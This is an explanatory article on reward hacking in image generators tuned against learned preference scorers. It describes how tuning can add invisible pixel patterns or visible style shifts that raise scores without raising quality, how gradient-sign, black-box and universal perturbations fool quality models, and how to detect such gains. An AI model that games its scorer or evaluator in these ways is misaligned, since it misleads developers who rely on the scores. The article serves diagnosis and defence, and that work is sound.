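# Invisible pixel patterns and visible style shifts in image generators tuned against learned scorers

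## What are image scorers, and how are generators tuned against them?

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it to imitate images from the web, many of which are blurry, badly framed or wrongly captioned. They therefore often add a second round of training so that its pictures get higher scores from an *image scorer*, also called a *reward model*. This is a learned model that takes an image, often with its prompt, and outputs a number meant to predict human judgement. Developers use a scorer because paying people to judge every picture generated during training would be too expensive.

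A generator's score can rise while its pictures get no better. Sometimes the generator learns to add pixel patterns that raise the score but that people can't see. In other cases its pictures shift visibly towards loud colour, gloss and one recurring face. They can also develop visible grain or speckle, which researchers often describe in the same words as the invisible patterns. Knowing what a scorer computes and how training connects it to a generator helps to tell these outcomes apart.

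### CLIP and the four common scorers

Most scorers start from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network encodes images and the other encodes text, each turning its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step took a batch of N pairs and raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) of the N true pairs, while lowering it for the N² − N mismatched ones. As a result, the embedding of a dog photo ends up close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog". CLIP wasn't trained to judge image quality, so a scorer also needs human ratings.

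The simplest of the four scorers is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets. It began as a filter for training data, and Stability AI researchers pre-trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the filtered dataset, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an audit of the predictor. For the predictor's second version, LAION gathered 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from a photo-contest site, all rated on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor takes only the image as input, so a beautiful image can get the top score even if it doesn't match the prompt.

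Descriptions of its design differ slightly. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call it a feedforward neural network on top of CLIP, while Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call it a linear model. Both are right in a sense, because IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five linear layers in a row with the nonlinear functions between them commented out, and a chain of linear layers is itself one linear function. The score is then w·e + b, where e is the image's CLIP embedding, scaled to length one, and w and b are fixed. Any change to the pixels that turns the embedding towards w, the single direction in CLIP's space that counts as "beautiful", raises the score.

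The other three scorers take the prompt as well as the image, and they learned from comparisons between pictures made for the same prompt. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) hired 57 annotators and collected 798,090 choices. The pictures came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. The researchers instructed annotators in writing to put the more attractive and less distorted picture first even where the other one matched the prompt better, so the choices leaned towards looks over content from the start. They then fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, on these choices. The HPSv2 score is the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the image's, times 100.

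PickScore has almost the same design, but its training judgements came from different people. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where anyone could type a prompt, get two pictures, and pick one or declare a tie. They fine-tuned CLIP-H on 583,747 of these judgements, from 4,375 users. These users had written the prompts themselves, so they knew what they were hoping for, which a hired annotator can't know.

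*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds its scorer on BLIP, another model trained on images and text. CLIP processes the picture and the prompt separately until the final comparison, but ImageReward mixes their features through cross-attention, which lets the processing of each word draw on parts of the image. A small network then outputs the score. The dataset contains 136,892 comparisons between pictures generated from 8,878 prompts. Annotators rated each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt.

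For all the differences in data, the three preference scorers share one training loss. If people preferred image x₁ to image x₂ for prompt c, the loss is

−log σ( r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (PickScore counts a tie as half a win for each side.) Only the difference between two scores enters. An isolated score therefore means little, and the loss puts no direct limit on the score of a picture unlike anything in the dataset. Tuning a generator is a fairly efficient way of producing such pictures.

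All four scorers also work on a shrunken copy of the image, about 224 by 224 pixels. Wu and colleagues list that size for HPSv2, with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the encoder divides the copy into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 21 pixels for every one in the copy, so very fine detail mostly averages out before reaching the scorer's network.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

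Most of these generators are latent diffusion models. They generate a compressed version of the picture, an array of numbers called the latent, and convert it to pixels only at the end.

Sampling starts from pure random noise. At each step t a network, the denoiser, takes the current latent zₜ, the prompt and the step number, and outputs ε, its estimate of the noise in zₜ. A common sampler called DDIM uses that estimate twice. It first computes a guess at the finished latent,

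ẑ₀ = (zₜ − σₜ ε) / αₜ

where αₜ and σₜ are fixed numbers that say how much picture and how much noise zₜ should contain at that step. It then mixes some of the noise back in for the next, slightly cleaner step:

zₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ ẑ₀ + σₜ₋₁ ε

Fifty steps is typical. DDIM adds no randomness after the starting noise, while other samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, and this difference matters for reinforcement learning. After the last step, a separate network called the decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

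The early steps determine what is in the picture and where, and the late steps determine texture, colour and other fine detail. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed the same division in tuned generators by switching off the tuned weights during one stretch of steps at a time. But the network uses the same weights at every step, so any change to them can affect both layout and texture.

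### The objective

Write θ for the generator's weights and x for the picture it makes from prompt c and some starting noise. Tuning looks for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ]

where E is the average over prompts and starting noise. The formula asks for a high score and for nothing else. It contains no term for realism, for variety, or for staying anywhere near the pictures the original generator made.

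A common addition is the *KL penalty*, which charges the tuned generator for drifting from the original:

J(θ) − β · KL( tuned ‖ original )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. If each step of a diffusion model draws the next latent from a Gaussian of fixed width, the divergence between two models at that step is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and so to the squared difference between their noise estimates. Clark and colleagues implement the penalty as β‖ε(tuned) − ε(original)‖² and compute it only at the last denoising step. The penalty depends on how far these estimates drift, regardless of whether a person could see the resulting change.

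### Gradient tuning

A scorer is a neural network, so one can compute its derivative, which shows how much the score would rise if any given pixel became slightly redder or darker. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, the derivative has 786,432 values, one for each channel of each pixel. *Gradient tuning* uses the chain rule to carry the derivative back from the score through the resizing to 224 pixels, the decoder and some or all of the denoising steps, and so computes how to change the denoiser's weights. The scorer and the decoder stay fixed.

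Memory is the practical obstacle. The chain rule needs the intermediate values of every network call, and fifty denoising steps mean at least fifty calls. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the naive cost for Stable Diffusion at about a terabyte of GPU memory. Two tricks bring it down. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when the calculation needs them. The other trick, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights W frozen and adds a small correction, so that a layer computes

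h = Wx + BAx

where A and B are thin matrices with few entries. Training changes only A and B, about 800,000 numbers in their setup against 800 million in the full model. The correction starts at zero, so the tuned generator begins as an exact copy of the original. It also stays separate from W, and anyone can later multiply it by, say, 0.5 to get a model roughly halfway between the two.

The three best-known gradient methods differ mainly in how far back along the denoising steps they carry the derivative.

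ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, passes the score's derivative back through a single call of the denoiser. It runs the sampler without tracking derivatives until a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th of 40. At that step it predicts the finished latent, ẑ₀, directly, decodes the prediction and scores it. The step is chosen at random because always using the last one made training unstable. ReFL also alternates these updates with ordinary training on image-text pairs, which keeps the generator close to its original behaviour, much as a KL penalty would.

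DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, always scores the finished picture. In its basic form, it backpropagates the gradient of that score through all fifty sampling steps. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps and treats the result of the earlier ones as a fixed input, so DRaFT-1 uses only the final step. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, reduces the variance of the one-step gradient estimate by adding a little noise to the finished latent again, twice in their runs, and combining the gradients from the repeated last step. Truncation limits which steps supply the training signal, but not what can change in the picture, because the updated weights are used at every step, including those that set the layout.

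Backpropagating through only a fixed number of final denoising steps biases the gradient towards whatever those steps control. AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, addresses this by choosing the number of steps at random for each update, from 0 to 50, so some updates carry information from the whole chain and others only from its end.

### Score-only tuning

*Score-only tuning* is reinforcement learning that uses the score of each sampled picture but not the score's derivative. The procedure would be the same if the scorer were a file-size counter or a person typing in scores.

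DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats denoising as a game of many moves. The situation at each move is the prompt, the step number and the current latent, and the move is the choice of the next latent. There is no payoff until the picture is finished, when the scorer gives its one number. For this to work the moves have to be random, so DDPO uses a sampler that draws each next latent from a Gaussian centred on the denoiser's output. The probability p of any move is then easy to compute, along with its derivative with respect to the weights. The update follows the average, over many sampled pictures, of

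r(x, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c)

The sum is the change in weights that would make this sequence of moves more likely, and the score sets how strongly to apply it. In practice, the scores are normalised first, so the update makes the moves behind below-average pictures less likely. Making pictures takes a lot of compute, so DDPO reuses each batch for several updates. It corrects for the batch being out of date by using the ratio of each move's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to limit how much any one batch can change the generator.

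The GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) family keeps most of this but judges each picture against others made from the same prompt. GRPO comes from the training of language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and each picture's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four pictures with scores of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 6.0 have a mean of 5.4 and advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last picture's moves more likely and the first two pictures' moves less likely. The advantages would be the same if the gaps between the scores were a tenth as large, so GRPO can change the generator just as much in response to a tiny difference in scores as to a large one. A clipped ratio limits each update, and many versions add a KL penalty.

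Two versions of GRPO for image generators recur in the literature, and Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe what each one trains on. DanceGRPO tunes diffusion models on CLIP and a later release of HPSv2. Flow-GRPO tunes flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, on a combination of PickScore and a test of whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement. The usual sampler for flow-matching models is random only at the start, so Flow-GRPO has to add noise to each step to give each move a probability.

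### Reward hacking

Hong and colleagues define *reward hacking* as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in makes performance on the true goal worse. Suppose annotators compared pairs of pictures of the same dog and mostly chose the one with richer colours. A scorer trained on their choices would give richer colours a higher score, and a generator tuned on that scorer would increase the saturation. For a while, people would agree that the pictures were improving. Eventually the fur would turn orange and the grass neon, but the score would keep rising because hardly any comparison in the data included an oversaturated picture.

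A more useful definition than "makes performance worse" is raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. This covers both the orange dog and the invisible pattern. Taken strictly, "makes performance worse" would exclude a generator that gains points from an invisible pattern, because its pictures look as good as before. Which of the two changes appears depends partly on whether the generator learned from the scorer's gradient or only from its scores.

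## What separates an invisible pixel pattern from a visible style shift?

To see why a tuned generator's scores have risen, its developers can compare its pictures with those the original generator makes from the same prompts and starting noise. If people can't tell a pair apart, yet the tuned picture scores higher, the gain comes from an invisible pattern. If the tuned pictures consistently have more vivid colour and smoother skin, the generator has undergone a style shift. Real cases are harder to classify, because tuning often moves objects around as well, and one generator can produce both an invisible pattern and a style shift.

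### Four measurable differences

Whether a change is invisible depends on who looks and how. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set a threshold for invisibility in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, a study of models that rate how good a picture looks without considering any prompt. They altered twelve photographs to change a model's rating, and made 32 versions of each alteration at different strengths. Fifteen people saw each altered photograph and its original for one second apiece, with a half-second grey screen between them, and said whether the two looked different. A change counted as invisible if viewers failed to notice it 75% of the time. Someone who zooms in, or flips quickly between the two pictures, may well notice more.

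The size of the pixel change is a rougher guide. Each colour channel of an ordinary image file has values from 0 to 255, and nearly all the changes that passed the viewers' test were smaller than 4 levels. When the same researchers allowed changes of up to 8 levels in an attack on one model, the photograph developed visible "mosquito" noise. But large changes can also go unnoticed. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along every sharp edge by dozens of levels, and nobody sees a difference. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guardians of Image Quality* that recolouring can also look natural despite large pixel changes.

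Spatial frequency is the number of times brightness or colour alternates across the width of a picture. Most attacks on neural networks add high-frequency noise. A shift towards warmer colour changes low frequencies, while gloss and poreless skin also change middle and high ones. The common scorers use a copy of the image 224 pixels wide, which can hold at most 112 cycles, while an image 1,024 pixels wide can hold 512. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels properly, an invisible pattern that works on such a scorer must contain waves at least about nine pixels long in the large image, so it can't consist only of the finest speckle.

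A pattern that recurs across a generator's output points to a style shift only if people can see it. A style shift runs through the whole output, while an attack usually fits one image, but some attacks use a *universal* perturbation, a single fixed pattern that works on almost any picture. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), perturbations made for one image don't carry over to others, while universal ones can carry over to new images, other CLIP models and other tasks. A generator uses the same weights for every picture, so it could plausibly learn a universal pattern.

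### Visible noise, extra limbs and giant lettering

Visible noise often arises in the same way as an invisible pattern, but is strong enough to see. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the penalty for altering the photograph and only maximised the rating, all four of their quality models gave higher ratings to pictures with obvious distortions. Researchers often don't separate the two. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, groups oversaturated colour, artificial texture and high-frequency grids as low-level artifacts. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, call reward hacking a form of adversarial attack, although the pictures in their example get visibly worse.

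Hong and colleagues found a different kind of change, structural errors, in the output of generators tuned by reinforcement learning. Examples include duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one containing such errors, and counted how often a scorer rated the sound picture higher. HPSv2 did so in 53% of pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 42% and ImageReward in 68%, where chance would give 50%. HPSv2's scores therefore hardly reflect these errors. The errors probably appear because the score doesn't discourage them, which is a different failure from rewarding them, although the aesthetic predictor's 42% hints at a slight bias toward the flawed pictures.

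Lettering changes the content of a picture. Some developers reward a generator when a text-reading program can read the words that the prompt asked for. *GDRO* (2026) describes the text becoming so dominant that the program gives it a perfect 1.0, while the rest of the picture loses detail and drifts from the prompt. Words in a picture can also raise a CLIP-based score directly, which researchers call a typographic attack. Tuning against preference scorers can instead produce garbled text that the prompt didn't ask for. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a tuned generator writing such strings on a napkin.

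### Why the difference matters

An invisible pattern leaves the picture usable but makes its score meaningless. This harms anyone who relies on the score, such as a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring version of a generator. Quality scores are also used outside training. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues note that some search engines, including Microsoft's Bing, use quality models to rank image results.

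A style shift makes the picture itself worse. In one of Ban and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the manner of the Swedish artist Elsa Beskow. The original generator produced one, but the tuned generator produced something close to a photograph. Cleaning an image before scoring it can stop an invisible pattern from distorting the score, but it would not restore the style the prompt asked for.

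### Re-scoring after compression, blur, resizing or noise

*Adversarial purification* means processing an image before scoring it, in the hope of destroying any hidden pattern while leaving the picture intact. It can also help test what a score depends on. A score that depends on a fragile pattern should fall sharply after mild JPEG compression, while one that depends on saturated colour, a recurring face or large lettering should hardly change, because those features survive compression. Visible noise is an intermediate case, since compression removes fine grain but leaves coarse blotches.

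Gushchin, Abud and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They applied 14 attacks to 1,000 photographs to raise the ratings of seven image-quality models, then measured how well various treatments undid the attacks. "Score error" below is the gap between the treated photograph's rating and the original's, as a share of the model's full range. The rank correlations compare the models' ratings with human ones. The last column gives the error when the attacker knew about the treatment and could pass gradients through it.

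| Treatment before scoring | Rank correlation, clean photos | Score error after attack | Rank correlation after attack | Score error, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60% | 0.453 | – |
| JPEG | 0.735 | 11% | 0.718 | – |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 12% | 0.703 | 32% |
| Mirror flip | 0.768 | 10% | 0.710 | 88% |
| Added noise | 0.707 | 17% | 0.693 | 56% |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 14% | 0.598 | 81% |
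| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18% | 0.347 | 49% |

JPEG compression nearly restored the original ranking. Blur reduced the score error too, but it left the ranking worse than no treatment did and also damaged the ranking of clean photographs, probably because it removes real detail, a loss that a quality model should detect. *MJ-Bench* (2024), a test suite for image scorers, includes 700 blurred pictures to check whether scores respond to this damage. A lower score after blurring may mean that the scorer is working properly. All these figures are averages over very different attacks and models, and the spread is wide.

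Clean images need the same treatment for comparison. In *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) tested 16 treatments on a quality model called Linearity. JPEG compression changed the ratings of clean pictures by about 17%, blurring by 24% and flipping by only 4%. They report identical results for JPEG and resizing, so one set may be a copying error. Flipping is a gentle test because it keeps every detail, but it's a poor choice for a picture with lettering or a prompt that mentions left and right.

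The informed attacks matter because gradient tuning resembles them. The tuning gradient passes through the step where the scorer shrinks the picture, so any pattern that tuning produces has to survive shrinking. Resizing a picture by a few percent before the scorer shrinks it to 224 pixels therefore tests very little, because the small copy comes out almost the same. If developers also train through simulated compression, the generator may learn patterns that survive compression. The benchmark used attacks on photographs, and its seven models included none of the common preference scorers, so its percentages may not carry over to tuned generators.

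Another version of the test averages the score over many random alterations. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) started from a dog made by a GAN, an older kind of image generator, and searched for a picture with a high CLIP score for "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the dog stayed a dog with slightly different colours. *FuseDream* then maximised the average score over randomly recoloured, shifted, resized and partly blanked-out copies, and the dog became a white cat. The plain score rose about as much as before, but raising the plain score alone had not raised the average in the same way. A gain in the plain score without one in the average is therefore suspicious.

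### Comparing frequency spectra

A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, and the power spectrum gives the strength of each. Comparing the average spectrum of many pictures from the tuned generator with that of many pictures from the original can reveal a pattern too faint to see. An invisible pattern should add a little power at particular frequencies, and visible noise should add more. A change of colour or lighting should appear mainly at low frequencies.

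The comparison has to cover the whole spectrum, because total power would hide the effect. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 levels, their variance is 2,500. A pattern of plus or minus 2 levels has a variance of 4, or 0.16% of the picture's. The pattern can stand out only in bands where the picture itself has little power.

Looking only at the highest frequencies can also mislead. A pattern that lines up with the scorer's 16-by-16 grid of patches would repeat every 64 pixels in a 1,024-pixel image, which is quite coarse. Sharper hair or rougher fabric also raises the high end of the spectrum, as noise does. A spectrum shows what changed in the pictures, but not whether the scorer responds to that change. One can test this by filtering out the suspicious band and scoring the pictures again.

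### Checking with a held-out scorer

If a pattern exploits a quirk of one scorer, a different scorer shouldn't reward it. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Their invisible changes cut the rank correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings from about 0.9 to between −0.18 and 0.24. When the changes were made to mislead a different model, the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.98, mostly above 0.8. But their four models worked in very different ways. One used hand-designed statistics, another used a learned codebook of image patches, and the other two were different neural networks.

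Image scorers are often much more closely related. HPSv2, PickScore and CLIPScore (the plain CLIP similarity between image and prompt) all use the same backbone (starting network), the ViT-H/14 version of CLIP, according to *ReNO* (2024). *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) tested image changes of at most 2 levels on several vision-language models. Attacks built on ALBEF transferred better to TCL, which differs from ALBEF only in its parameters, than to CLIP, which has a different design. A pattern that raises HPSv2 may therefore raise PickScore too, and it would be easy to mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

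This weakens some published checks. Kim and Sim tuned a generator on HPSv2 and used PickScore and ImageReward in place of human judges. They acknowledge that this works only if the scorers make up for each other's weaknesses, and only ImageReward has a different backbone from HPSv2, BLIP. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports no reward hacking when tuning with plain CLIP, PickScore or HPSv2.1, but all three are CLIP models, so they amount to fewer than three independent checks. HPSv3 would be a better scorer to hold out from such a run because, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), it builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also takes images, and on about a million human comparisons.

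Scorers with different backbones can still have overlapping data. HPSv2 and ImageReward, for example, both draw on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and generated images. More importantly, any taste that annotators everywhere share, such as a taste for rich colour, will end up in every preference scorer. A held-out scorer is therefore a reasonable check for invisible patterns but a weak one for style shifts, because its score may rise along with that of the scorer used for tuning.

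### Asking people

Researchers can ask viewers whether two pictures differ or which one is better. For an invisible pattern, viewers should see no difference and split evenly on which is better. They notice a style shift at once, but their votes can go either way, because people often prefer a little extra contrast in a quick comparison. Viewers who are asked only which picture is better may therefore endorse the first stages of a style shift.

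Ban and colleagues noticed that a single picture often doesn't show whether a style shift has made it too photorealistic, so they compare each tuned picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. They show each pair to an AI judge in both orders, in case position affects the verdict. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that begin to produce pictures outside the original generator's range. This drift is easy to notice with a text-reading reward but hard to notice with PickScore, because the pictures still look good.

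Human tests also need to check that participants are paying attention. In *IOI* (2024), a study of attacks on quality models, each online participant compared twelve pairs of videos, including two with an obvious difference to catch anyone who wasn't. At a much larger scale, Ban and colleagues entered their tuned generators in Arena, a public site where users vote blind between two pictures. Their version of the generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points over the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This is good evidence that people liked the pictures, but it doesn't show whether they had also become more alike.

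### Computing FID

FID compares a large set of generated pictures with a reference set. It passes both through an image classifier, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the classifier's features for each set, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A style shift should raise FID because colours move away from the reference and repeated faces reduce the variety that Σ measures. Visible noise should raise it too. An invisible pattern should barely change FID, and a few duplicated limbs may also have little effect.

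FID depends heavily on the reference set. A generator that turns every requested cartoon into a photograph could get a better FID if the reference set consists of photographs. If the set consists of the original generator's pictures, FID measures how far the tuned generator has moved from them, so real improvements count as distance just as faults do. Small pixel changes can also affect FID because it uses features from a neural network classifier. FID describes sets of thousands of pictures, so it can't identify a fault in a single one.

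### A worked example

In an invented example, the original generator's picture has an HPSv2 score of 26.0, and the tuned generator's picture, made from the same prompt and starting noise, scores 30.0. After a developer saves both as mildly compressed JPEGs, the original picture scores 25.5 and the tuned picture scores 27.0. The tuned picture's drop doesn't prove by itself that there was a hidden pattern, because compression removes some detail from any picture. The useful measure is the gap between the two scores, which shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.5, so more than half of the gain depended on something that mild compression destroys.

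The detail lost to compression may have been visible. Compression would also remove visible fine grain, as well as eyelashes or fabric weave that the tuned generator had learned to draw better. Viewers can check whether the lost detail was visible by comparing the two uncompressed pictures. The remaining 1.5 points may not reflect a real improvement either, because stronger colour survives compression and a coarser hidden pattern may too. One picture can't show what the generator usually does, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison over a few hundred prompts. If the gap had stayed at 4.0 after compression, a fragile pixel pattern would be an unlikely explanation, and the developer should look first at the colours and the faces.

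## Can an image scorer be fooled without any visible change?

Researchers can test a scorer without a generator by computing the derivative of a photograph's score with respect to every pixel value, then changing the pixels directly. They have raised the scores that many image-quality models give this way, sometimes with changes that viewers failed to notice. They have hardly tested the scorers that developers use to tune generators, so the argument that those can be fooled has to rely on results from closely related models.

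### Why tiny changes add up

Take the simplest possible scorer, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

r(x) = w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has n = 150,528 values. Let each run from 0 to 1, so that one level in an ordinary image file is 1/255. Now move every value by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score rises by

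Σ wᵢ · ε · sign(wᵢ) = ε Σ |wᵢ|

Every term in this sum is positive, so nothing cancels. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 1/255, changing each value by one level raises the score by 150.528/255, or about 0.59.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each value moves up or down by the toss of a coin, the terms mostly cancel. The average change is zero and the typical change is

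ε √(Σ wᵢ²) = (1/255) × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.0015

The chosen pattern changes the score √n times as much as the random one, or about 388 times. So a scorer can be steady under ordinary camera noise but very sensitive to one particular pattern of the same strength.

The weight of 0.001 is arbitrary and cancels out of the ratio. In general, the ratio equals Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²), so it depends on how evenly the scorer spreads its weight over the pixels. Weights drawn from a bell curve give about 310. A scorer that used only a hundred values would give at most 10.

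### Where real networks depart from the linear argument

For small changes to any given picture, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient of the score in place of w. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, relies on this approximation. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign for that value.

For very small changes, the approximation seems to hold quite well. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for the most damaging change within limits of 1, 2 and 3 levels per value. On one set of photographs, the DBCNN model's rating moved roughly in proportion to the limit, by 11%, 22% and 30% of the largest change its scale allowed.

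The gradient can change over a larger step because the network is not linear. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) attacked 15 quality models, once with a single step and once with many small steps that recompute the gradient each time. The single step lowered the ratings from two of the models, HyperIQA and a model named Linearity. A linear scorer's rating could not fall after a step along its own gradient. The many small steps raised both models' ratings strongly, so a direction that raised the rating existed but changed along the way.

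Scores also have upper limits. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and the LAION predictor's w·e + b can't exceed ‖w‖ + b, because e has length one. Pixel values can't exceed 255, and a change of less than half a level disappears when the values are rounded to save an ordinary image file.

### Attacks on image-quality models

Most of the evidence concerns image-quality models, which ignore the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran the best test of invisibility so far, in which fifteen viewers screened the altered photographs. The screening left 192 pictures, one for each combination of four quality models, four measures of similarity and twelve photographs. The least stable model was UNIQUE, a neural network trained on six collections of human ratings. Its scores typically moved most of the way to the far end of the scale.

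Where the changes appeared depended on what each model measures. CORNIA compares patches of the picture with a learned codebook that contains many edge filters, and the changes that misled it clustered along edges and in strong textures. It was also easier to raise the scores of poor pictures and to lower the scores of good ones. Invisible changes may therefore raise the score of a modern generator's picture less than that of a blurred photograph.

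Antsiferova and colleagues found that models differ widely in how much an attack raises their ratings. They rescaled the ratings so that unaltered pictures ran from 0 to 1, then averaged the gain over nine attacks. MANIQA gained 0.10, NIMA 0.17, CLIP-IQA 0.26 and PaQ-2-PiQ 0.52. FPR gained 2.59, more than twice the range of its ratings for unaltered pictures. The averages include attacks that people can see, so they overstate what an invisible pattern could do. The more robust models tended to crop or resize their input. The common scorers also resize, which may help them a little.

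An attack that adds 10 to 20 points out of 100 to every picture's score can leave the ranking much the same, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Score Changes*. They therefore chose target scores that would scramble the order and altered each picture to approach its target. The rank correlation turned negative for all four models they tested. For a tuned generator, though, a uniform gain may matter more, because a pattern present in all its pictures would lift their scores above a rival's without changing their order.

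Attackers can also manage without the gradient, but they need many tries. Ran and colleagues used only the ratings themselves. Their search starts by randomly adding or subtracting 3 levels at every pixel value. It then overwrites a few square patches of that change with new random values, keeps the result if the rating moves in the intended direction, and repeats this 10,000 times for each picture. The patches start at a fifth of the picture's width or more and shrink as the search goes on. The final pictures moved the ratings by 18% to 49% of the possible maximum, depending on the model and dataset. In the plotted runs, the effect was still growing after 10,000 tries.

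The linear argument explains why this works. A random change has a tiny effect on the score, but the effect is rarely exactly zero, so keeping only the changes that help, out of thousands tried, adds up to a large effect. The argument also explains why the method needs so many ratings, since each rating gives one number about the scorer, while a gradient gives 150,528.

### One pattern for many pictures

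All these attacks tailor the change to one picture. Universal perturbations are more worrying for a tuned generator. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, trained one for each of seven quality models. They treated a 256-by-256-pixel pattern like the weights of a network, added it to 10,000 photographs in small batches, and adjusted it to raise the average rating.

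They then tried the pattern for PaQ-2-PiQ, which rates pictures out of 100, on 200 new photographs, and compared it with an attack that ran 1,000 gradient steps on each photograph separately. The average gains in points were as follows.

| Strength of the pattern (in levels out of 255) | Universal pattern | Separate attack on each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (about 5) | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| 0.04 (about 10) | 17.1 | 39.9 |
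| 0.1 (about 26) | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.2 (about 51) | 60.9 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 (about 153) | 79.1 | 77.8 |

Shumitskaya and colleagues report that the universal pattern achieved 70% of the separate attack's gain in 0.1% of the time. But 70% is an average over all the strengths they tried, most of them far too strong to be invisible. At about 5 levels, which is still slightly more than nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues' viewers failed to notice, the universal pattern achieved only 15% of the separate attack's gain. Even that comparison is rough, because the separate attack limited its mean squared error, not its largest change. Shumitskaya and colleagues describe the distortion as noticeable at high strength. They judged it almost invisible when they concentrated it in high-contrast areas, and it still raised the rating. Yang and colleagues, however, call the imperceptibility of universal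 patterns unsatisfactory.

The patterns also survived compression. The researchers tiled the pattern across each full-HD video frame at strengths of about 5 to 20 levels, then compressed the video with an ordinary codec. Four of the seven models, including the one that agreed best with human ratings in an independent benchmark (MDTVSFA), still gave clearly inflated ratings.

The other three scorers, KonCept512, SPAQ and NIMA, resisted the patterns. In a later benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, similar patterns raised the ratings that KonCept512 and SPAQ gave, and only NIMA still resisted well. NIMA rates aesthetic as well as technical quality, so it is the closest of the seven to an aesthetic scorer, but one resistant model is weak evidence that aesthetic scorers in general are resistant.

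A generator's weights can produce a different change for each picture, so it isn't limited to one fixed pattern. The closest parallel is a follow-up by the same team, *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023). They trained a network once to produce a change that raises the rating of any picture it is given. The network was much faster than step-by-step attacks and outperformed the universal pattern. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) reports that fitting the noise to each picture also left the pictures looking better. So one set of weights can hold a general method for raising a quality model's ratings. These results don't show whether a generator would find such a method during tuning, because it must also learn to make the picture.

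### Do the results carry over to the common scorers?

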